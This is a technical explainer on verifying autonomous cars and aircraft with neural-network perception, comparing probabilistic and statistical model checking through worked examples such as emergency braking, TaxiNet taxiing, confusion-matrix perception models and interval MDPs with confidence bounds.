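# Verifying autonomous systems with learned perception: the limits of probabilistic and statistical model checking, and the alternatives

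## The system to be verified and the two model-checking methods

An autonomous system with learned perception is a car, aircraft or robot that acts on the output of a machine-learned component, usually a neural network that estimates the machine's position or surroundings from camera images or other sensor data. Formal verification uses mathematical models to prove that a system meets a stated requirement. Because the network sometimes makes errors, engineers can rarely prove that the system will always meet the requirement, so they compute the probability that it will. For an autonomous car, an assessor needs to know the probability that the car hits an obstacle and how far that result can be trusted.

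Two methods supply such a figure. Probabilistic model checking (PMC) computes it from a finite mathematical model of the system, while statistical model checking (SMC) estimates it from randomly generated runs. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), an overview of the field, places both among the current techniques for verifying autonomous systems.

### The closed loop

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) divides a vision-based system into a sensor, a perception network, a controller and the physical dynamics. Its example is an aircraft that taxis by camera. The camera takes a picture, the network uses it to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line, and the controller uses that estimate to choose a steering command. The aircraft (the "plant", in control engineering) then moves. Engineers call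 this a closed loop because each movement changes the next picture the network receives.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) write the same loop as four equations in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. The equations are given here with the sensor noise renamed *w* to avoid confusion with speed.

| Component | Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) | The next state follows from the present state x and the command u |
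| Sensor | y(t) = g(x(t), w(t)) | The image y depends on the state and on random noise w |
| Perception | z(t) = h(y(t)) | The network turns the image into an output z, such as "obstacle" or "no obstacle" |
| Controller | u(t) = c(z(t)) | The command depends on that output |

Engineers usually know f and c, since the plant follows known laws of motion and they designed the controller. The functions g and h are harder to analyze, because nobody has an exact formula for how a street in the rain becomes an array of pixels, and the network that processes the array may have billions of parameters.

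The network also lacks a usable specification of its own. No one can write down a condition on pixel values that holds for exactly those images that contain a stopped car. Mitra and colleagues note that it is unrealistic to define lane markings by the colour density of pixels, but easy to require that the network's estimate of the car's distance from the lane centre be close to the true distance. A tool that analyses only the network cannot check this second requirement, because the true distance is a fact about the road and not part of the network's input.

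Verification therefore sets a requirement for the whole loop in physical quantities, such as the aircraft's distance from the centre line. Such a requirement also accounts for differences in the harm that errors cause. A missed detection at 150 m may have no effect, but one at 20 m leaves the car closer to the object and still moving fast when the next image is taken. The network's average accuracy does not distinguish between the two cases.

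### The emergency-braking example

One example recurs in this literature and is simple enough to give in full. Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, consider a car that drives straight towards a stationary obstacle. Its state consists of two numbers, the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. With a time step τ and a braking command b, they change as follows:

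d(t) = d(t − τ) − τ · v(t − τ)

v(t) = v(t − τ) − τ · b(t − τ)

The new distance depends on the old speed, so a braking command shortens the distance travelled only from the following step onwards.

The controller computes two quantities. The time to collision, TTC = d / v, is the time left if the speed stays as it is. The warning index compares the distance with the distance the car needs for braking:

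WI = (d − D) / (v · T), where D = v · S + k · v² / (2a)

Here D is the critical braking distance, a the maximum deceleration, S the system's response delay (assumed negligible in this example), k a friction factor set to 1, and T the reaction time of an average driver, set to 2 s. A positive index means that a human driver in the same position would still be safe. If the car travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 10 m/s², D is 20 m. As the distance falls from 160 m to 50 m, the time to collision falls from 8 s to 2.5 s and the index falls from 3.5 to 0.75.

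The controller sets the braking level by comparing the index with a fixed threshold, C1, and the time to collision with another, C2. It does not brake if both quantities are above their thresholds, brakes lightly if exactly one is at or below its threshold, and brakes as hard as the car can if both are.

The car brakes only if it has detected the obstacle. The detector is YOLO, a family of neural networks that find objects in images quickly. In the 2021 version of the example, a majority-vote filter passes a detection to the controller only if at least two of the last three images produced one. The chance of detection rises as the car approaches, and successive detections are correlated because the weather and the viewpoint hardly change between images. A missed obstacle is the only perception error in this model, so once the detector has reported the obstacle, the controller works with the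 correct distance.

The requirement is that d stays above 5 m at every step. This is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens, so a finite run is enough to show a violation. The car always either stops or collides, which limits the length of a run.

An assessor can first estimate the collision probability by simulation. In 2021, Cleaveland and colleagues ran the controller 300 times in CARLA, a driving simulator, starting the car 160 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. The car crashed 20 times, which puts the collision probability between 0.04 and 0.10 with 95% confidence. In the 2025 paper, Cleaveland and colleagues used a newer detector and started the car at the same speed from only 50 m. It crashed in 330 of 500 runs, and the corresponding interval is 0.62 to 0.70. We can learn little about the two detectors from this comparison, because the second car had less than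 a third of the distance in which to detect the obstacle. The results do show that a collision probability is meaningful only for a specified starting state.

### Choices, schedulers and the minimum probability

To compute a probability instead of counting crashes, engineers replace the loop with a finite-state model, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, a function that gives the probability of moving from one state to another under a given action, and labels that mark states as, for instance, collisions. For each state and action, the probabilities add up to 1. The 2021 paper uses the term probabilistic automaton for a nearly identical model in which several choices in one state may carry the same action label.

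The appendix of that paper includes a braking case small enough to work out by hand. The time step is 1 s, the car has a single braking level of 10 m/s², there is no majority filter, and a collision occurs when the distance reaches zero. The chance of detection is 0.90 at 2 m, 0.85 at 3 m, 0.35 at 13 m and 0.30 at 14 m.

If the car starts 13 m from the obstacle at 11 m/s, it covers 11 m in the first second whether or not the detector finds the obstacle. If the detector misses it (probability 0.65), the car is 2 m away, still at 11 m/s, and crashes. If the detector finds it (probability 0.35), the car is 2 m away but has slowed to 1 m/s. A second detection (probability 0.90) then stops the car 1 m from the obstacle, but after a miss it can no longer stop in time. The probability of avoiding a crash is therefore 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315.

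If the car starts at 14 m, the first detection is less likely, with probability 0.30, but it leaves the car 3 m away at 1 m/s, with two chances to stop. At least one of these succeeds with probability 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.985, so the whole run is safe with probability 0.30 × 0.985 = 0.2955. Starting farther away makes the car slightly less safe because the detection curve is steep at this point.

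So far every step has a known probability. Now let the model merge the two starting distances into one state, as a model must do when it divides a continuous road into a finite number of cells. After a detection the car may be at 2 m or at 3 m, depending on where in the cell it started, and the merged model contains no information about that. Assigning a probability of one half to each would be a guess. The model leaves the choice open, and this is what verification engineers mean by non-determinism: several possible next steps with no probabilities attached. If the merged state takes the lower of the two detection chances, 0.30, the resulting MDP is this:

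| State | Available action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 13 or 14 m, 11 m/s | Move to 2 m | 2 m at 1 m/s with probability 0.30; crash with 0.70 |
| 13 or 14 m, 11 m/s | Move to 3 m | 3 m at 1 m/s with probability 0.30; crash with 0.70 |
| 3 m, 1 m/s | Continue | Stopped with probability 0.85; 2 m at 1 m/s with 0.15 |
| 2 m, 1 m/s | Continue | Stopped with probability 0.90; crash with 0.10 |

A scheduler, also called a policy, strategy or adversary, is a rule that fixes an action for every state and so turns the MDP into a purely probabilistic model. This MDP has two schedulers, since only the first state offers a choice. Under the scheduler that moves the car to 2 m, the probability of safety is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27. Under the other it is 0.30 × 0.985 = 0.2955. The minimum probability of safety is the lowest value over all schedulers, here 0.27. This is the figure that matters to an assessor,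 because the probability of safety is at least this high whichever action is chosen.

The safety probability of 0.27 combines the poor detection chance at 14 m with the bad landing point of a car that started at 13 m. No real car in the example has this probability, but the merged model allows the combination because merging discarded the information that would exclude it.

### What each method takes in and returns

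Probabilistic model checking takes a finite model, such as the table above, and a property written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a run unfolds over time. In the language of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, the query for the braking car would be `Pmin=? [ G d>5 ]`, which stands for the minimum probability, over all schedulers, that d is greater than 5 in every state of the run. One standard method computes the answer backwards from the end states. In the small example, the value is 0.90 at 2 m, then 0.985 at 3 m, and at the start it is the smaller of the two products. The tool returns this number and can also return a scheduler that attains it, so the engineer can see which sequence of open choices produces the worst case. Apart from numerical rounding, the answer is exact for the model, but the model may not match the car.

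Statistical model checking takes a source of random runs, a property that can be decided on each run, and a required precision. It generates runs, counts those that satisfy the property, and returns the proportion with a margin of error and a confidence level. PRISM's simulator does this directly from the written model, without constructing the full state space, and its manual recommends the technique for models too large for exact computation. A driving simulator can also serve as the source of runs. The number of runs needed depends on the required precision and hardly at all on the number of states. The result is only an estimate, and at 95% confidence about one such interval in twenty will miss the true value. Mitra and colleagues make a related objection to simulation, that a best-effort campaign with no stated guarantee may not give enough confidence to deploy a safety-critical system.

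### Conservative models

In the 2025 paper, Cleaveland and colleagues define an abstract model as conservative if its minimum probability of safety is no greater than the probability of safety in the system it represents.

The merged braking model passes this test because its minimum, 0.27, is below the true values for both starting points, 0.315 and 0.2955. If the engineers had collected their images mostly at 13 m and given the merged state a detection chance of 0.35, the minimum would have been 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315, which is too high for a car that starts at 14 m. If they had also replaced the open choice with the assumption that the car always lands at 3 m, the model would have given 0.345, which is above both true values.

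If the bound on the safety probability is too low, the manufacturer may have to refine the model, gather more data or improve a car that was already good enough. If it is too high, the assessor approves a car that fails more often than the certificate states, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. Cleaveland and colleagues call this a false positive verdict. A bound can also be too conservative to be useful. A safety probability of zero is a conservative bound for every car, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

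A model is also conservative only relative to the environment that its detection rates come from. If they come from the CARLA simulator, a conservative model bounds the car's safety in CARLA, and the bound applies to a real road only to the extent that the simulator's images produce the same errors as real ones.

In practice, engineers build the model in two parts and compose them. A perception model produces detections and misses at random, with probabilities taken from a table of measured error rates. A controller-plant model receives each detection or miss, updates the distance and speed, and passes the new distance back to the perception model. To make the controller-plant model conservative, engineers divide the distances and speeds into cells and give each cell a transition to every cell that a car starting anywhere inside it could reach in one step. Cleaveland and colleagues regard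 this procedure as well understood and treat the perception model as the open problem, because earlier methods either assumed that the measured table was conservative or allowed for only some of its errors.

The transitions to all reachable cells are non-deterministic, for the same reason as in the small example, and this greatly increases the computation needed. PMC has to follow every open choice through every later step, so the model it must build and solve grows quickly. In SMC, random runs are not well defined until something resolves the choices. PRISM's simulator resolves them by picking uniformly at random, and warns the user that it does so. On the merged braking model this would give an estimate near 0.283, halfway between the two schedulers and above the true minimum of 0.27. More runs would reduce the sampling error but not this bias. To look for the minimum by sampling, an engineer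 has to draw many schedulers and run a separate batch of simulations for each, and twenty independent two-way choices allow more than a million schedulers.

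## Turning a perception network into a table of error probabilities

The perception half of the model represents the camera and the neural network together. Engineers usually build it from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network produced each output for each true state. Developers routinely compute these tables for classifiers, so the data for this half of the model often already exists.

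### From labelled images to a Markov chain

The engineers first divide the world into a finite set of true states, such as "pedestrian", "other object" and "empty", and collect images with a known true state. They run the network on every image and count the outputs. If C[s, s′] is the number of images with true state s for which the network reported s′, the estimated probability of that report is

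α(s, s′) = C[s, s′] / (total number of images with true state s)

The table's size depends on how many states and outputs the engineers distinguish, not on how many parameters the network has. They can build the table without access to the network's internals.

Composing the table with the controller and plant means working out, for each state of the vehicle, which next state follows from each possible network output. The probability of moving to a given next state is the sum of the probabilities of the outputs that lead to it. The result is a Markov chain, which is an MDP with no nondeterministic choices.

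Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, work through the method on an invented table:

| True state | Reported "pedestrian" | Reported "object" | Reported "empty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

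A car drives along a road of 65 cells with a sidewalk next to cell 57. If a pedestrian is waiting on the sidewalk, the car must stop in cell 56; otherwise it must not stop there. It must never stop in an earlier cell. At each step the car advances by as many cells as its speed and can change its speed by one unit. After the report "empty" it accelerates up to its top speed, and after "object" it slows down to a speed of 1. After "pedestrian" it follows a plan that would bring it to a halt in cell 56.

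Suppose a pedestrian is waiting and the car starts in cell 1 at its top speed of 10. Braking at every step takes it 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells, to cell 56, so it must brake at every step to stop there. On each of the first nine steps, the reports "pedestrian" and "object" both slow the car by one unit, and their combined probability is 12/15. On the tenth step the car is at speed 1 and only the report "pedestrian" stops it, which has probability 10/15 because the network recognises the pedestrian in two images out of three. The probability of a correct stop is therefore (12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.0895. (The paper gives the result as 0.895, with the decimal point misplaced.)

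If an object is on the sidewalk instead, the same reasoning gives a probability of (13/15)⁹ × 2/15 ≈ 0.037 that the car stops when it should not. At lower speeds the car can recover from some errors, so there are many more paths to add up. Badithela and colleagues use Storm, a probabilistic model checker similar to PRISM, to compute the sum.

### Why higher pedestrian recall can lower the probability

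Recall is the share of actual pedestrians that the network reports. Precision is the share of its pedestrian reports that are correct. Developers of safety-critical detectors usually favour recall because they consider a missed pedestrian the worst error. But a network tuned to report pedestrians more readily also reports more pedestrians who are not there.

Badithela and colleagues vary precision and recall together and find that no single setting is best for every part of the requirement. Higher recall makes a correct stop more likely when a pedestrian is present, but the accompanying loss of precision makes an unnecessary stop more likely when there is none, which also violates the requirement.

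A car with a top speed of 1 shows the size of the effect, because its decision to stop depends on one image. Their formula for generating tables gives the following values for two illustrative settings:

| Situation | Recall 0.70, precision 0.90 | Recall 0.95, precision 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present, car stops as required | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| No pedestrian, car drives on as required | 0.96 | 0.80 |

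If a pedestrian is waiting on one approach in ten, the first detector meets the requirement 93% of the time and the second 81%. The second meets it more often than the first when pedestrians are present on more than about 40% of approaches.

This result depends on a requirement that treats a needless stop and a failure to stop for a pedestrian as equally bad, which few manufacturers would accept. They would do better to compute the two probabilities separately and set a limit for each. Even then, they could not determine from recall alone whether the car is within both limits.

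### Tables by distance and by what the planner needs

A single table averages over all distances, although detectors generally do worse on distant objects. It also counts every object separately, although a planner that stops for any pedestrian does not need their number. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, addresses both problems.

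The first change is to sort the labelled objects into 10 m distance bands and compute a separate table for each. As the car approaches the crosswalk, the Markov chain takes its probabilities from the table for the band the car is in.

The second table replaces object classes with propositions, statements that are true or false of the scene, such as "there is a pedestrian". With one proposition for pedestrians and one for obstacles, a scene has one of four labels: neither, pedestrian only, obstacle only, or both. If the network finds one pedestrian in a group of four, the class table records one success and three misses, while the proposition table records a single success because detecting one pedestrian is enough to make the planner stop. The number of labels doubles with each added proposition, so the method suits planners that distinguish only a few kinds of scene.

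They tested the tables with YOLOv3, an early version of the YOLO detector, on 85 scenes from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. The detector had been trained on a different set of images and found only 31 of 152 pedestrians within 10 m. At a top speed of 1, the car had only about a 20% probability of meeting its requirement. Splitting the table by distance roughly doubled the probability at low speeds, and using propositions also raised it.

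*Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a later thesis chapter based on these papers, contains results for a stronger detector, PointPillars, which works on laser-scanner data. From its counts, the shares of objects that the network classified correctly are:

| Distance | Pedestrians | Obstacles, including vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 m | 64% | 90% |
| 11–20 m | 66% | 86% |
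| 21–30 m | 62% | 77% |
| 31–40 m | 60% | 69% |
| 41–50 m | no data | 62% |
| All distances | 63% | 76% |

For obstacles, the pooled figure of 76% is too low for nearby objects and too high for distant ones. A model built on it could err in either direction, depending on how far the car is from the obstacle when it makes its critical decision. Splitting the data by distance makes little difference for pedestrians, because this detector misses about as many at 5 m as at 35 m.

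The same chapter describes how proposition tables can mislead. A laser scanner scans in all directions, so it can detect a pedestrian behind the car. If there are two pedestrians within 10 m, one on the crosswalk and one behind the car, and the network detects only the second, the proposition "there is a pedestrian" is true and the table records a success, even though the planner needed the first. The remedy is to divide each distance band into patches about as wide as a car, 2.5 m, and evaluate the propositions in each patch. In the nearest band, this lowers the success rate for the label "pedestrian only" from 72% to 65%. The resulting probability of a correct stop lies between those from the class table and the ungrouped proposition table. A less pessimistic table is therefore an improvement only if its labels match the distinctions the planner makes.

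The calculation also works in reverse, deriving the detection rate a network needs from the probability of success the system must achieve. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* does this in a case study of a car approaching a crosswalk. The car must stop correctly with probability at least 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d) when it starts d units from the crosswalk, for d between 1 and 10. To meet this requirement, the network must recognise pedestrians at a rate of at least 1.02 − 0.063d, and never below 0.6. The required rate is about 96% from one unit away and about 71% from five. The detector's developers can test it against these figures without running the car.

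### The TaxiNet case study

The most complete published example is *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), which analyses an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aeroplane on the centre line of a taxiway. The system's 24-layer network, TaxiNet, takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels and returns the aeroplane's distance from the centre line and its heading relative to it. On 11,108 test images supplied by Boeing, its average error was 1.185 m in position and 7.86° in heading.

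The controller in the study works with discrete values, so Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the position into five bins of 3.2 m each, from 8 m left to 8 m right, and the heading into three bins of about 23° each. They compute one table for position and one for heading. This is the heading table:

| True heading | Images | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
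| Left | 2,101 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 1,972 | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

The network chose the correct position bin in 62% of all images and the correct heading bin in 70%. Its position estimates were best on the centre line (84% correct) and worst in the outermost left bin (25%), which fits the training data, where most images showed the aircraft near the centre. It confused the left and right sides of the taxiway in only 8 images, but it reported a left heading in 11% of the images where the aircraft was pointing right.

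The rest of the model is a short PRISM program. The controller has three actions: straight on, left and right. The movement rules assign one next bin to each combination of position, heading and action. A counter limits the run to N steps. The variable ranges allow at most 12,960 × N states, or 388,800 for N = 30, but the aircraft can reach far fewer. PRISM answered each query in about a tenth of a second on a laptop.

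Păsăreanu and colleagues compute two probabilities. The first, written `P=? [ F cte=-1 ]`, is the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway by moving more than 8 m from the centre line. The second is the probability that its heading exceeds 35°, beyond which it would be hard to manoeuvre. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight.

For N = 4, which allows three movements, the probability of leaving the taxiway is about 0.009 and that of exceeding the heading limit is about 0.017. Both can be calculated by hand from the published program. Almost all of the probability of leaving the taxiway comes from one sequence, in which the network's errors make the aircraft turn right when it was heading straight (probability 0.27) and then go straight twice when it should have corrected its course (0.20 and 0.17). A developer can use this to see which table entries are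 worth improving.

**Run-time guards.** The study also tests a filter that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. Using a separate set of 5,554 images, the researchers looked for patterns of activity inside the network that always occurred with an error of more than 1 m or 5°. The system discards any image that produces such a pattern and takes another. After ten rejections in a row (an adjustable limit), it aborts or switches to a safe mode.

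The guard accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images, or 82%. On the accepted images, the average errors fell to 1.07 m and 6.39°, and the share of correct bins rose to 66% for position and 76% for heading. With the new tables, the two failure probabilities for N = 4 fell by more than half, to about 0.004 and 0.008.

The guard lowered accuracy from 66% to 63% when the aircraft was in the first bin to the right of the centre, where 353 of the 407 rejected images had been classified correctly. The loop still became safer because the gains elsewhere mattered more, but the accuracy figures alone were not enough to establish that.

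**Confidence intervals.** The entries in the tables are estimates from a finite sample. To account for this, Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT, a tool that computes an interval for the system-level probability from the counts. They obtained intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, but only up to N = 4, because the analysis exceeded a two-hour limit for larger N. Even for these intervals, they had to leave out every transition that did not occur in the data. On a query small enough to run both ways, this cut the time from 141 to 6 seconds and hardly changed the interval. However, leaving out these transitions assumes that an error absent from the sample is impossible, and the sample for the outermost left bin has only 398 images.

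The intervals cover only sampling error in the tables. The study assumes that position errors and heading errors are independent, although both come from the same image. The movement rules are also not conservative in the sense used for the braking car. An aircraft in the central bin that is "heading straight" may be 1.5 m off the line and pointing 11° away from it. If it continues straight, the model keeps it there, but the real aircraft drifts out of the bin. A conservative model would include both outcomes as an open choice.

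### DeepDECS: splitting the table and choosing the controller

DeepDECS (Călinescu et al., 2024) keeps the images that fail a verification check, whereas a guard discards them. It applies one or more checks to the network's output on each image, such as whether the output stays the same under small changes to the image. It then builds a separate confusion matrix for each combination of results, so n pass-or-fail checks give up to 2ⁿ matrices. The controller receives the check results along with the network's output and can respond differently to verified and unverified outputs.

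The TaxiNet counts show why this is useful, although that study did not use them in this way. When the network reported "heading left" and the image passed the check, the aircraft really was heading left in 1,902 of 3,366 cases, or 57%. When the image failed the check, this was true in only 108 of 994 cases, or 11%. A sensible controller would correct to the right in the first case and probably do nothing in the second. (The exact percentages depend on how often each heading occurs in the test set.)

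DeepDECS then searches automatically for a controller that assigns an action to each combination of inputs so that the probabilistic model meets its requirements. The search space can be large. TaxiNet has 15 possible outputs, and one check doubles the number of controller inputs to 30. With three possible actions for each, there are 3³⁰ possible controllers, about 2 × 10¹⁴. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, who built on DeepDECS, the method does not compute confidence intervals. Its guarantee therefore assumes that the estimated tables are correct, and the search may favour controllers that score well because of errors in the estimates.

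### Errors that persist from one image to the next

In all of these models, the chance of an error depends only on the current abstract state. Given that state, the Markov chain draws each output independently of earlier outputs. In reality, successive errors are correlated, as in the braking example.

The effect on a collision probability can be very large. Consider a car that avoids an obstacle if it detects it in at least one of its last few images, and suppose that one obstacle in five is hard to see. The detector misses a hard obstacle in 80% of images and an easy one in 5%. Averaged over all obstacles it misses 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 20%, and this average is all that the confusion matrix contains. The car crashes if every image is a miss:

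| Model of the detector | Copies of each state | Crash probability, 3 images | Crash probability, 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table, independent errors | 1 | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| Table that includes the previous output | 2 | 8.5% | 3.6% |
| Table that includes the previous two outputs | 4 | 10.3% | 6.4% |
| Actual value | – | 10.3% | 6.6% |

With five images, the plain table understates the risk by a factor of about 200. Every entry in it is correct, and more images of the same kind would not improve the result.

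Assuming independence can also make the estimate too pessimistic. If the same car needed three detections in a row to stop, the plain table would give a probability of 0.8³ = 51%, but the actual figure is 69% because detections also cluster. The car that must brake on all ten steps is another such case. The direction of the error depends on whether the controller needs one success or an unbroken series. If it needs something in between, such as two detections out of three, the direction may not be obvious in advance.

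The TaxiNet study's analysis of its guard makes the same assumption. Each image fails the check with probability 0.179, so the probability of ten failures in a row is about 3 in 100 million, and Păsăreanu and colleagues conclude that the aircraft will almost never abort. But the ten images show nearly the same view. If a failed check were followed by another failure 90% of the time, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.179 × 0.9⁹, or about 7%.

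The repair in the table above makes recent outputs part of the state. The engineers estimate the probability of a miss separately after a detection and after a miss, and the state records which of the two came last. For a detector with two possible outputs, storing the last k outputs multiplies the number of states by 2ᵏ. A model with 10,000 combinations of distance and speed grows to 80,000 states with three stored outputs and to about 10 million with ten. A car whose controller filters detections over several images already has to store some of them, so part of this increase is unavoidable for such a car.

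The number of states grows much faster for a network with more possible outputs. Each remembered TaxiNet output multiplies the number of states by 15, so remembering two multiplies it by 225.

The data requirement grows as well. A joint TaxiNet table with one remembered output would have 15 × 15 = 225 rows, so each row would get an average of 49 of the 11,108 images. The images would also have to come from continuous recordings, because independently drawn images, which the study assumes, contain no information about what follows a miss. How many outputs the model should remember depends on the cause of the errors. A brief reflection may affect two images, but fog affects the whole run. Engineers can handle fog better with a separate table for each weather condition.

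Many vehicles also have a tracker, which keeps a record of an object for a while after the detector loses it. Badithela and colleagues leave tracking out of their model and give this as one reason for their low probabilities, since a car with a tracker need not change its plan when the detector misses an already detected pedestrian in a single image. To include a tracker, engineers must also add its memory to the state. The tracker helps only after the first detection, so it makes no difference if the detector misses the obstacle in every image.

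## How much labelled data the perception table needs

Each entry in a perception table is estimated from a finite number of images, so it is almost always a little too high or too low. Suppose a detector finds the obstacle in 90% of images at every distance, and the engineers test it on 100 images in each of 42 distance bins. In any one bin, there is a 0.45 probability that they count more than 90 detections, in which case the table overstates the detection rate. This is practically certain to happen in at least one bin. Some of the errors cancel, but an overestimate may fall at the distance that determines whether the car stops in time.

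Errors that never occur in the sample are harder to notice, because the table gives them a probability of zero. TaxiNet's outermost left bin has 398 images available. If an error occurs in none of them, a 95% confidence interval for its probability still extends to 0.9%.

Cleaveland and colleagues (2025) replace each estimated rate with an interval and have the model checker assume the worst rate inside it. With less labelled data, the intervals are wider and the safety bound is lower.

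### Interval MDPs and the worst case

An interval MDP is an MDP in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities instead of a single one. The probabilities can take any values within their ranges, as long as those for all outcomes of an action add up to 1. *Robust Verification and Control under Uncertainty* (Parker, 2025) uses the term "robust verification" for such work on models learnt from data.

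The checker works backwards from the end states, as it does for an ordinary MDP. When it reaches a state, it has already computed the minimum probability of safety from each next state. With only two outcomes, a detection and a miss, it uses whichever end of the detection interval gives the lower result. This is usually the lower end, but the method also works when it is the upper end.

If the engineers know each detection chance in the merged braking model from the first section only to within 0.05, the intervals are 0.25–0.35 at the start, 0.80–0.90 at 3 m and 0.85–0.95 at 2 m. The minimum probability of safety is 0.85 at 2 m and 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.97 at 3 m. At the start, it is the smaller of 0.25 × 0.85 and 0.25 × 0.97, which is 0.2125. The minimum with single values was 0.27, so uncertainty about the detector lowers it by about six percentage points.

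If the network has more than two outputs, the checker first gives every output the lower end of its interval. It then assigns the remaining probability to the output with the lowest safety value, up to that output's upper end, and goes on to the next lowest. For example, a network may report a pedestrian as follows:

| Report | Interval | Safety after this report | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
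| Empty | 0.15–0.25 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Object | 0.10–0.20 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Pedestrian | 0.60–0.75 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

The lower ends add up to 0.85. Of the remaining 0.15, 0.10 goes to "empty" and 0.05 to "object", which gives a minimum of 0.9365. The procedure needs little more than a sort at each state. PRISM 4.8.1, the version Cleaveland and colleagues used, supports interval MDPs directly.

If a transition's probability interval starts at exactly zero, the transition may not exist at all. This only lowers the bound for the braking car, whose runs are always finite, but it can change the answer completely for a system that runs indefinitely. A robot that frees itself with a probability between 0.01 and 0.1 at each step is certain to get free eventually, but if the interval is 0 to 0.1, the minimum probability of ever getting free is zero. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov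 Decision Processes* (2026) describes a sampling procedure that, under the paper's assumptions about the system and with enough samples, gives every transition either a probability of exactly zero or an interval that starts above zero. An alternative procedure in the same paper uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change, and can produce intervals that start at zero because it includes transitions that never occur in the data.

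### Computing the intervals

Cleaveland and colleagues' method starts from a list that gives, for each frame, the true state of the car and whether the network detected the obstacle.

The engineers first divide the state space into bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of frames. The choice made little or no difference in the synthetic experiment described below. The bins do not have to match the cells of the controller-plant model, because extra non-deterministic transitions can account for a cell that overlaps two bins.

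For each bin, Cleaveland and colleagues then compute a Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. If the network detected the obstacle in k of n frames, the lower end is the detection rate at which the probability of k or more detections is α/2, and the upper end is the rate at which the probability of k or fewer detections is α/2. For 90 detections in 100 frames and α = 0.05, the interval is 0.824 to 0.951. They chose this type of interval because it contains the true rate with probability at least 1 − α. The textbook formula based on the normal distribution doesn't guarantee this, and it gives an interval of zero width when the network detects the obstacle in every frame.

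One 95% interval is wrong at most one time in twenty, but the safety bound relies on all the intervals at once. If 42 intervals were independent and each had a 95% chance of being right, all of them would be right only 12% of the time. The method therefore divides the permitted error among the bins. For an overall confidence of 1 − α and |S| bins, each interval has confidence

1 − α / |S|

The union bound says that the probability of at least one of several events occurring is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most |S| × α / |S| = α. The bins do not have to be independent, which matters because frames from the same drive fall into many bins.

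With 42 bins and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval needs a confidence of 99.88%. This makes the interval about 65% wider than an ordinary 95% interval, and the engineers would need about 2.7 times as many frames to restore the original width.

These intervals cover only the average detection rate in each bin. A car at the far edge of a bin may have a lower rate than the average, and the checker has to allow for a car anywhere in the bin. The third step therefore widens the intervals. The engineers fit a logistic regression to all the frames, which gives a smooth S-shaped curve LR(x) for the detection probability in state x. For each bin s, they take the difference between the highest and lowest points of the curve:

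δ(s) = max LR(x) − min LR(x), for x in s

They widen the interval by δ(s) at each end, and any result below 0 or above 1 has to be cut off there. The rate at any position in a bin differs from the bin's average by no more than the whole change across the bin, so the widened interval covers every position if δ(s) is at least as large as the true change.

Composing the resulting perception model with a conservative controller-plant model gives an interval MDP. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability of safety lies between the minimum and maximum safety probabilities of this MDP if the intervals are correct. The result therefore holds only with the confidence chosen for the intervals, or "with a user-specified probability", in the words of the abstract of the conference version, *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025). A complete statement of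 the result includes two probabilities, for example that the car is safe with probability at least 0.30, at 95% confidence. The 95% means that the bound would be valid in at least 95% of repeated data collections.

### Choosing the bin width

Narrow bins contain fewer frames, which makes the Clopper-Pearson intervals wider. They also produce a larger model, which takes longer to check. Wide bins reduce both problems, but their intervals need more widening because the detection rate changes more between the bin's edges.

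For their CARLA experiment, Cleaveland and colleagues collected about 181,000 frames over about 210 m, or roughly 860 frames per metre. Suppose the detection rate is 0.9 in every bin and the confidence is 95% across all bins together. With 5 m bins, there are 42 bins of about 4,310 frames each, and the exact confidence interval for each bin's detection rate is 0.884 to 0.914, or about ±0.015. With 1 m bins, there are 210 bins of about 862 frames each, and the interval widens to 0.858 to 0.934, or about ±0.038.

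These figures favour wide bins because they leave out the widening. For the detection curve that Cleaveland and colleagues used in their synthetic experiment, δ can be calculated exactly. The curve falls most steeply at 35 m, where the detection rate is 0.5. With the data volume of the CARLA experiment, the margins on either side of the estimate in a bin centred there would be as follows (the sampling margins use the normal approximation):

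| Bin width | Frames per bin | Sampling margin | Widening δ | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 431 | 0.093 | 0.012 | 0.105 |
| 1 m | 862 | 0.063 | 0.025 | 0.088 |
| 2 m | 1,724 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| 5 m | 4,310 | 0.025 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
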